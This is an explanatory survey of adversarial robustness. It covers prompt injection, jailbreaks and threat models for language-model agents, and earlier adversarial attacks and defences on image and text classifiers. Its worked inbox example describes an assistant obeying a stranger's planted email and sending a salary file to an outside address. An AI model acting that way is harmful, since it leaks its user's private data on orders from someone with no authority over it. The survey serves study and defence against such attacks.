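# Adversarial Robustness of Deployed Transformer Language Models and Agents

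## What does adversarial robustness mean for a language model or an agent?

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps its intended behaviour on inputs chosen by an attacker. Machine learning researchers first applied the term to programs that sort images, files or messages into categories. It now also covers large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. Companies build chat assistants, coding tools and office software on these models. Much of what these products read comes from people unknown to both the company and its customer, and some of those people write to change what the product does.

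Ordinary test scores say little about this. A benchmark draws questions from a fixed pool and reports the share that the model gets right, which is an average. Attackers don't draw from the pool. They look for one input that fails and then use it as often as they like. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, accordingly equates accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance. In symbols, let $f$ be the model, $x$ an ordinary input, $y$ the right answer, and $A(x)$ the set of inputs that the attacker could put in place of $x$, including $x$ itself. Then

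$$\text{accuracy} = P\,[f(x) = y]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = P\,[f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \in A(x)]$$

A mail filter could sort 99 of every 100 ordinary messages correctly and still have a robust accuracy of zero, if every message has some rewording that the filter gets wrong. The result of the second formula depends largely on the set $A(x)$. When the attacker may write an entire email, that set is far too large to check, so testers attack the system and count the failures. Their count is a lower bound on the system's failures, since an attack that nobody tried might have worked.

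### What the model reads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. The context window holds all the tokens that the model can take into account when it produces the next one. This text usually comes from several sources. The system prompt, which tends to come first, contains the application developer's instructions, such as what the assistant is for and what it must not discuss. The user's message, any documents or search results, and the model's own earlier output follow in the same sequence.

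An agent is a language model connected to tools so that its output causes actions, whereas a plain chatbot can only answer. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, which is a piece of output in a fixed format that names a function and its inputs, such as "send email" with a recipient and a text. Ordinary software outside the model recognises the format, runs the function and puts the result into the context window for the model to use in its next step. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), US federal guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, uses much the same definition: an agent typically consists of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools.

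### A stranger's instruction in an inbox

Suppose an office worker has an AI assistant that can read her mail, open her documents and send messages. She asks it to summarise the morning's inbox. The model issues a tool call, the software fetches twelve messages, and their text enters the context window. One message, from a stranger, includes a few sentences telling the assistant to find a salary file and send it to an outside address. The model issues one tool call to open the file and another to email it, and the software runs both from the worker's account. She still gets her summary, which may be accurate.

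| Text in the context window | Who writes it | Can the stranger change it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The assistant's developer | No |
| Request for a summary | The worker | No |
| Eleven routine messages | Colleagues, customers, newsletters | No |
| Twelfth message | The stranger | Yes, every word |
| Salary file | The worker's employer | No, and the stranger cannot open it either |
| Tool calls | The model | Only by way of the twelfth message |

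The harm occurs when the software sends the file, not when it reads the twelfth message. The stranger never had access to the documents, and an assistant without that access could not have given the file away. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies this gap between the attacker's access and the agent's as a main reason attacks on agents are dangerous, since agents often hold files, stored credentials and connections to internal services that the attacker could never reach alone.

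*LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents, includes a case very close to this one, in which an email describes sending a mail summary to an outsider as an approved workflow.

The worker's colleagues email requests all day, so a request alone is not suspicious. The twelfth message is a problem because its author has no authority to direct the assistant. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of the attack, which involves three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for the user, and an outside source that the agent consults but that has no legitimate authority over it. A robust assistant would mention the stranger's request in the summary and leave the file where it is.

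### Describing the attacker

We can judge whether the assistant is robust only against a specified attacker. A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change.

NIST distinguishes four goals an attacker may have: making a system unavailable, making it work against its intended objectives, extracting private information, and getting help with misuse that the system's owner has tried to prevent. An attack can involve more than one of these, as when the stranger gets private information by making the assistant work against its intended objectives.

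An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the model's internal numbers and can compute which changes to a text will have the most effect, to black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separately considers knowledge of the particular target, which in the example would be whether the stranger knows that a salary file exists and what it is called. The same paper assumes an attacker who knows the agent's whole design, including its prompt templates and tool formats. This assumption comes from Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who knows little more than that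 the application runs on a language model. Both assumptions are reasonable, because an attack is more alarming if it needs little knowledge, and a defence is more useful if it holds against an attacker who knows a lot.

Access means what the attacker can reach or change. A user has query access and can type to the model directly. A stranger has what NIST calls resource control, the ability to modify something that the system will later read, which is easy to get. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no access to the channel between user and agent, only a way to place content in a web page, email, document or database record that the agent will read.

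The last part of a threat model is the attacker's budget, meaning money, computing power, time and number of tries. This part is often vague, although it matters a good deal. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses that attackers could exploit with more time, more resources or better luck.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection, which researchers first reported in 2022, can be direct or indirect. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, whose message overrides the developer's or operator's instructions. This usually harms the operator, for example when a user extracts a confidential system prompt or gets an agent to run hostile commands on the company's database. In indirect prompt injection, as in the inbox case, a third party plants instructions in content that the model reads, and the victim is often the user.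 *AgentVisor* (2026) distinguishes the two by which part of the input changes. Let $I_u$ be the user's request, $C_t$ the outside content at step $t$, and $\delta$ the text the attacker adds. A direct attack changes $I_u$ to $I_u \oplus \delta$, where $\oplus$ means adding the text. An indirect attack changes $C_t$ to $C_t \oplus \delta$ and leaves $I_u$ unchanged.

*AgentSys* (2026) gives three reasons why the indirect form can do more damage. An innocent user triggers the attack just by asking the agent to fetch something. The agent's tools let the attack cause harm well beyond bad text. One attacker can also plant attacks in many pages or documents and reach many agents without interacting with any of them directly.

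A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is again the user, but the people at risk are mostly others whom the user could harm with that help.

Sources disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. NIST counts a jailbreak as one kind of direct attack, and OWASP, a software security foundation, describes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the name "prompt injection", objected when a report on attacks against machine learning put jailbreaks under direct prompt injection, calling it a misclassification (Willison, 2024). Liu and colleagues also separate the two. In their account, a jailbreak gets the model to carry out the task in the prompt, which it would otherwise refuse as unsafe, while an injection gets it to carry out a different task, which may be harmless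 in itself.

The distinction matters for defence. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, separates "alignment bypass", which defeats a model's refusals, from "capability abuse", which steers an agent into using permissions it already has. The worker's assistant mails documents every day at her request, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to protect her from capability abuse. A planted request to mail a document looks dangerous only to someone who knows where it came from. A single attack can combine both types, for instance when a planted email contains a jailbreak.

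The official vocabulary may still change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) is a draft successor to NIST's 2025 taxonomy and is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

### An exact definition

Liu and colleagues offered the first formal definition of prompt injection. The user has a target task, made up of an instruction $s^t$ and data $x^t$. The attacker has an injected task, with its own instruction $s^e$ and data $x^e$. An attack $\mathcal{A}$ combines these into compromised data:

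$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e)$$

Without an attack, the application sends the text $s^t \oplus x^t$ to the model $f$ and returns $f(s^t \oplus x^t)$. Under attack, it sends $s^t \oplus \tilde{x}$ instead. The attack succeeds if the application then accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task. The attacker can put anything into the data but cannot alter $s^t$ or tamper with the model.

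In the inbox example, $s^t$ is the request for a summary together with the developer's instructions, and $x^t$ is the mail without the stranger's sentences. The injected instruction $s^e$ is to find a file and send it. The injected data $x^e$ are the details this instruction needs, namely the description of the file and the outside address. The compromised data $\tilde{x}$ are the twelve messages the software fetched.

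The fit is good, except that Liu and colleagues had in mind applications that return a single answer, such as a program that screens job applications. An attack on such an application replaces the right answer with another, but the worker's assistant did both the user's task and the attacker's. NIST's description covers this case because it says a hijacked agent performs the attacker's task instead of, or in addition to, the user's. *AgentVisor* also fits agents better because it defines the outcome as a tool call. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on the system prompt, the user's request, the history so far and the outside content, and the attack succeeds once one of those actions is one the attacker wanted.

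### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. It needs a number of attempts beside it, because an attacker who may try again and adjust will succeed more often than one who gets a single shot. For $k$ attempts,

$$\text{ASR}_k = \frac{\text{cases in which the attacker succeeds within } k \text{ attempts}}{\text{all cases}}$$

The attack resistance rate is $100\% - \text{ASR}_k$ for the same $k$. If testers run 500 variants of the inbox case with one attempt each and the file is leaked in 20, the attack success rate is 4% and the attack resistance rate is 96%.

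Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. *LivePI* checks whether the attacker's concrete goal was achieved, which for the inbox would mean that the file reached the outside address. The worker cares about this outcome, but measuring it can make a less capable model look robust. If the assistant obeys the stranger but attaches the wrong file, the case counts as resistance.

Liu and colleagues faced the same difficulty and used two measures. The first scores how well the model performs the injected task under attack. The second compares the model's response under attack with its response when asked to do the injected task directly, so a model that obeys the injection but makes its usual mistakes still counts as compromised. Across ten models and 49 pairings of tasks, their strongest attack averaged 0.62 on the first measure and 0.78 on the second, where 1 is the maximum.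 Those models date from 2023 and the scores are out of date, but the gap between the two averages shows how much the choice of measure can matter.

### The cost of a defence

An attack resistance rate means little without a measure of how much useful work the system still does. An assistant that never opens any mail has a resistance rate of 100% but is useless. NIST recommends evaluating the two together and plotting them against each other. A defence is clearly worse than another if it scores lower on one measure and no higher on the other. If one defence is safer and the other is more useful, the deployer has to choose between them.

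The 2023 experiments included summarisation, so they come close to the worker's case. With no defence, the strongest attack on GPT-4 scored 0.75 when the target task was to summarise a text. Having the model paraphrase the text first lowered that score to 0.16, but it also lowered the quality of summaries when there was no attack, from 0.38 to 0.22 on a scale that measures word overlap with a reference summary. Warning the model in the prompt that malicious users might try to change the instruction lowered summary quality by about as much, to 0.23, and left the attack's score at 0.73.

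Detectors can also fail by flagging clean inputs. Liu and colleagues tested one that prompts GPT-4 to say whether it would let a given text through. It caught all of the strongest attacks, but it also flagged 93% of clean inputs when the application's task was to detect hate speech, and 83% when the task was to detect spam. Blocking 93% of clean inputs would make a hate-speech filter unusable. Liu and colleagues suspected that the model's training had made it too cautious.

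Liu and colleagues note that detecting an attack without being able to recover the clean data still results in a denial of service. In the worker's office, an assistant that accurately detects planted instructions and abandons the summary whenever it finds one would keep the salary file safe, but any stranger could block her morning summary with one email.

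## What did attacks on earlier deep networks teach?

Before language models became products, researchers studied adversarial robustness mostly in image classifiers, which take an image's pixel values and return a label. The main results date from 2013 to about 2020. Their figures are now out of date, but researchers still use the methods and still make some of the same mistakes.

### The first adversarial examples

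Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a deep network labelled correctly, changed the pixels by amounts too small to see, and got wrong labels. They called the altered images adversarial examples. To find one, they posed an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$, find the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

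$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An exact solution is usually too hard to compute, but a standard optimiser found approximate solutions that worked for every image the researchers tried, in every network they studied. They altered a varied set of photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich".

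Random noise does far less harm than deliberate changes. On handwritten digits, noise that made the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs might resemble the rational numbers, so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet close to virtually every test image. They said they did not understand how often such inputs occur.

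### Many small pushes in the same direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who may change each input by at most $\epsilon$ does best by raising every input that has a positive weight and lowering every input that has a negative one. With $n$ inputs and a mean absolute weight of $m$, the score then moves by

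$$\epsilon \, m \, n$$

If a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs and a mean absolute weight of 0.1, an attacker who changes each input by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score can move it by 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5. If the classifier answers "cat" for any score above zero, an image that scored −3 now scores 2 and is labeled "cat". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if every weight has size 0.1, they typically move the score by only about 0.16. The attacker's advantage also grows with the number of inputs. With 100,000 inputs, the same change of 0.05 per input moves the score by 500.

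Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore applied the same idea to them in what they named the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The loss $J$ measures how wrong the network's output is for image $x$ with true label $y$, and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The method uses only the gradient's sign, moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one gradient calculation, whereas the 2013 method needed a long search. On handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average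 confidence of 97.6%.

Because the attack took little compute, it was also practical to train networks on the images it produced. Mixing newly altered images of digits into the training data cut the error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped.

### The min-max objective

A network that withstands a one-step attack may still fail against a more patient one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore began by writing down what a robust network should achieve against any allowed attack, and trained for that:

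$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

$L$ is again the loss, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of images and labels, and $S$ the set of changes the attacker may make. They trace this kind of objective to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on minimising the maximum risk in the 1930s and 1940s.

The inner loop attacks the network using projected gradient descent. It starts from a random allowed change to an image, then repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back into $S$ if it has left. The outer loop trains the network by adjusting $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked images, and the inner loop then attacks the updated network again. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the inner loop took seven steps of 2 brightness levels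 each, on a scale from 0 to 255, and could change each pixel by at most 8 levels in total. Each update of the network therefore takes several times as much computation as in ordinary training.

The inner loop finds only local maxima, so a low loss does not prove the network robust on the images in question, as it would if the loop always found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker relying on gradients would not do much better, which is reasonable given the evidence but not proven.

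On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, their network classified 98.8% of ordinary images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. Accuracy was 93.2% under a single, shorter run of the same attack, so the result depended on how long and how many times they ran it. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so training for robustness lowered that accuracy by about eight points.

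Adversarial training could fail when the training attack was too weak or the network too small. Networks trained on one-step attacks with a large $\epsilon$ resisted those attacks but had no resistance to iterative ones. Small networks trained against the strong iterative attack sometimes assigned every image to one class. Developers later adapted adversarial training to language models.

### Attacks on a model nobody can inspect

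The methods above need the network's gradients, which the owner of a commercial system can keep secret. This secrecy gives limited protection, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model also fools another.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether images altered to fool one network would also fool another trained on different data. They split the MNIST training images in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. Digits altered just enough to fool the first network raised the second network's error rate to only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes by more than half, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while its error rate on equally large random noise stayed below 3%.

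Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used the transfer of adversarial examples between models as a method of attack. The attacker trains a substitute model, if necessary by sending inputs to the target model and recording its outputs, then creates adversarial examples against the substitute and sends them to the target. The attack worked even between different kinds of model, such as decision trees and support vector machines.

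Transfer is unreliable, though. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the models and data. Forcing a particular wrong label is harder than causing any error. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) cites an earlier attack on Clarifai, a commercial image classifier, in which only 18% of such targeted examples transferred. The paper's own method queries the target model many times instead of relying on transfer, and it succeeded in at least 94% of cases.

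### How the defences fell

Dozens of defences followed, and most were later broken. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust against an attacker who knows the whole model.

Seven of the defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They made the gradient less useful for finding adversarial examples, but the examples still existed. Some inserted a step that has no usable gradient, some added randomness, and others ran the image through such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. An attacker can substitute a smooth approximation for the blocked step when calculating the gradient, average over the randomness, or rewrite the problem to bypass the long computation.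 These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

One of the six defences replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers had reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and the new attack reduced this to 0%. They had reported 80% when the defence was combined with adversarial training, and this fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone did better, with Mądry and colleagues' network keeping 47% accuracy in the same study. The combined model had trained against an attack that was too weak, and had learned to resist only that attack. Another defence resized and padded images at random. Its designers had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried it out and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

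They also listed results that should make a tester suspicious, such as an attacker without access to the model doing better than one with full access, or random guessing finding adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. If accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change an image without limit, the attack is at fault, because any image can then become any other.

Researchers took the advice, at least formally. The share of new defences that their designers tested with an adaptive attack, one fitted to the particular defence, rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from major conferences. Most offered no improvement over an undefended or baseline model. One deliberately masked its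 gradients, although the paper explaining why this fails had appeared two years earlier.

The attacks on the thirteen defences needed no new techniques and were generally simpler than those the designers had tried. The designers' usual error was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test. This is a problem for anyone who wants a standard benchmark, and evaluators of language-model defences have since faced it too.

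### A guarantee, and its limits

A proof would end the cycle of defence and attack, at least for the attacks it covers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found one that works for large networks. Take any classifier $f$, add random Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to the image many times, and return the label that $f$ gives most often. Suppose $f$ gives the top label with probability at least $p_A$ and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change to the image shorter than

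$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius $R$ is about 0.64. The idea is that a small deliberate change gets lost in much larger random noise, so it can shift the vote only by a limited amount.

On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, the method certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. That radius covers a change to one pixel of half the brightness scale, or to a hundred pixels of about 12 levels out of 255 each. At a radius of 3, the method certified 12% of test images.

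The theorem is sound, but it covers less than "certified robust" might suggest. It applies only to changes whose length $\|\delta\|_2$ is below a limit, and gives no guarantee against rotating the picture or replacing part of it. Even a faint change to a whole image can exceed the limit. Altering every colour value of a 224 by 224 image by 4 levels out of 255, a common test on ImageNet, gives a length of about 6. The certified answer may also be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same. Since nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly, Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image and left up to a 0.1% chance of an invalid certificate. The procedure abstains when the vote is close, and an attacker can provoke abstentions.

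### Why do adversarial examples exist?

The linear account explains how tiny changes add up, but it explains less about why training gives weight to so many fragile patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these patterns are useful. They define a feature as any number computed from the image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed change to the image. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so networks also learn features that are predictive but fragile and invisible to people.

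"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers slightly altered CIFAR-10 training images so that a standard network assigned each one to another class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that any person would still call a dog might now carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right when the wrong labels had been picked at random, and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule, such as turning every dog into a cat, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class. Guessing would give 10%. The imperceptible changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes. This could also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since networks that learn from similar data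 tend to pick up the same fragile features.

Ilyas and colleagues conceded that adversarial examples can have other causes, and pointed to some that another researcher had built without using non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether these features are generally useful. A newer proposal attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that this is at least one cause and possibly the main one, but notes that no explanation is widely accepted. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. The non-robust feature and superposition accounts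 may be compatible, since in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together.

Researchers also dispute whether making a classifier robust necessarily reduces its accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a constructed task in which it does. One feature matches the correct label 95% of the time and is hard to alter. Many other features are each only weakly related to the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. An attacker can reverse that average by shifting each weak feature slightly. In this task, any classifier with an error rate of $\delta$ without attack has an accuracy of at most $19\delta$ under attack, so a classifier that is 99% accurate without attack is at most 19% accurate under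 attack. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate in both cases.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that an allowed change can push across the line between classes. A training method that trades this error off against the error on unaltered images won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

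*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if images of different classes lie far enough apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust within a certain radius. This doesn't conflict with Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, because the classes in their task overlap. Such a classifier may well exist for real photographs, and the open problem is how to train one.

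### Robust image classifiers in 2026

In practice, adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean images, though by less than it once did. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifiers. Under attack, with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, it gets 75.28% right. Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% in 2017 with the same limit, though against a different attack. The leaderboard's CIFAR-10 entries in the comparison end in 2024. On average, adversarially trained models had clean accuracy 3.5 to 17.5 points lower than ordinary models of the same or a closely related design, depending on the dataset and the kind of change allowed.

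The best listed model still misclassifies about a quarter of images under attack, although the task has only ten classes and the changes to the images are hard to see. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that adversarial training remains robust in tests but scales poorly to large models and does not protect against kinds of attack not used in training. It finds no defence satisfactory overall.

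### Why text has no small change in pixel values

All of these results depend on a limit such as $\epsilon$. Such a limit works for images because pixel values are quantities. A brightness of 101 is close to 100, and if every value in a photograph moves by one level, the photograph still shows the same thing and its correct label stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues could justify a particular limit because ordinary digital images discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to anything finer.

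Token IDs are arbitrary labels, so tokens 100 and 101 need not be related, and nothing lies between them. The smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes one token, and it can reverse the meaning, as when "not" is removed from "do not send the file". A tester can count edits, but the count is a poor guide to whether the correct response has changed. The smoothing guarantee depends on Gaussian noise, which cannot be added to a word.

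Text can be attacked even though it is discrete. The defence that turned pixels into ones and zeros fell to zero accuracy when used on its own, and an attacker can search by trial and error without a gradient. The min-max objective still makes sense for text, but someone has to decide what belongs in the set $S$, which Tsipras and colleagues call a domain-specific question. For the assistant that summarises an inbox, a limit on edits would not cover the attack, because the stranger writes a whole new email and there is no original to measure a distance from.

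## What changed when transformers replaced earlier text models?

Text has no natural equivalent to a limit on how much each pixel can change, so researchers who attacked text models had to decide which changes to allow. Until about 2018, most of these models were recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and update a running summary, or convolutional networks, which process a few neighbouring words at once. Each model performed one task, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

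### One sentence too many

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) let the attacker add a sentence to a paragraph as long as the correct answer stayed the same. They used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase from its paragraph. One question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph identifies him as John Elway. A strong model answered correctly at first, but switched to a made-up quarterback after the attacker added a sentence about him playing in a made-up "Champ Bowl".

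A program drafted these sentences by swapping key words in the question for antonyms or related words, inventing a fake answer of the right type and turning the result into a statement. Paid workers fixed the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The attacker tried up to five versions on the model and kept the one that lowered its score the most. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When the attacker instead picked one version at random, it fell to about 47.

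People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 89.2 with one random sentence added, and 79.5 on the worst of five versions. Jia and Liang attributed most of the drop to 79.5 to ordinary slips, because five versions give a person five chances to make a mistake. Taking the worst of five lowers models' scores in the same way, so the random-sentence score is the fairer comparison with people, and models still did far worse on it.

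A second attack added ten English words in any order, chosen by a search that could query the model thousands of times per question. The average score of the four models tested fell to 6.7. Jia and Liang contrasted the reading models with image classifiers, which fail by reacting to changes that don't matter. The reading models missed changes that did matter, and treated a sentence about another person in another year as if it answered the question.

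Other attackers substituted words or letters. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) compared several of these attacks on a recurrent classifier of film reviews. One that misspelled and replaced words succeeded 86.7% of the time and changed 6.9% of the words. Another, which only replaced words, succeeded 97.0% of the time but changed 14.7% of them. The paper's own method, TextFooler, succeeded 99.7% of the time and changed 5.1% of the words, using an average of 666 queries per review.

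### Attention in place of recurrence

A recurrent network can't process the thousandth word until it has processed the 999 before it. This made training slow, because the work on a single text could not run in parallel. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the running summary and let each token draw on all the others directly. They called the design the transformer. Its central operation is

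$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query describes what information is relevant to the token, the key describes what the token can be matched on, and the value is the information it passes on. The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain these vectors for all the tokens. The product $QK^T$ scores how well every query matches every key. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps them from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying these weights by $V$ gives a weighted average of the values.

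Suppose the keys have 64 entries and one token's query scores 16, 8 and 0 against three tokens. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's new vector is therefore about two thirds of the first token's value vector plus smaller fractions of the other two.

The original design ran eight of these calculations side by side in each layer, with different learned matrices. The formula ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a code for each token's position to its vector. When the model generates text, a mask stops tokens from drawing on later ones. The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, but the hardware can compute them all at once. A word at the start of a document can also influence one at the end in a single step. The larger of the two translation models trained in 3.5 days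 on eight graphics processors and beat the best previous English-to-German systems.

Faster training made large-scale pretraining practical. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a huge body of text, for instance by predicting missing words. A short second round of training, called fine-tuning, then adapts a copy to a particular task. Google's BERT, released in 2018, learned from roughly 3 billion tokens. Developers could fine-tune it to judge reviews, answer questions or compare sentences, instead of building a separate network for each task as they had before.

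### Better with unfamiliar text, still easy to attack

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested thirteen models on seven datasets, training them on one kind of text and testing them on another, such as short reviews by professional critics and then long ones by the public. When the text changed, a recurrent model's score at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing fell by more than 35%, while the score of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, rose slightly. BERT was also trained on telephone transcripts to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It got 81.4% right on telephone speech, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversation.

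None of this text came from an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial examples, which they said often have little to do with real-world performance. The transformers' advantage may also depend on the kind of unfamiliar text. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (2022) and found that the pretrained transformers were less robust than older designs when part of the data was noisy.

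TextFooler tests a model against an attacker with access only to the model's answers and confidence scores. The attack finds the words that matter most to the answer and replaces them with close synonyms until the answer changes. It rejects any replacement that changes the sentence's meaning too much according to an automatic measure. Jin and colleagues ran it on up to 1,000 texts per task against three kinds of classifier.

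| Task | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 78.0% → 2.8% | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% |
| Long film reviews | 89.2% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% |
| Business reviews | 93.8% → 1.1% | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% |
| News topics | 91.5% → 1.5% | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.2% → 12.5% |
| Fake news | 96.7% → 15.9% | 94.0% → 16.4% | 97.8% → 19.3% |

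*Accuracy before and after the attack.*

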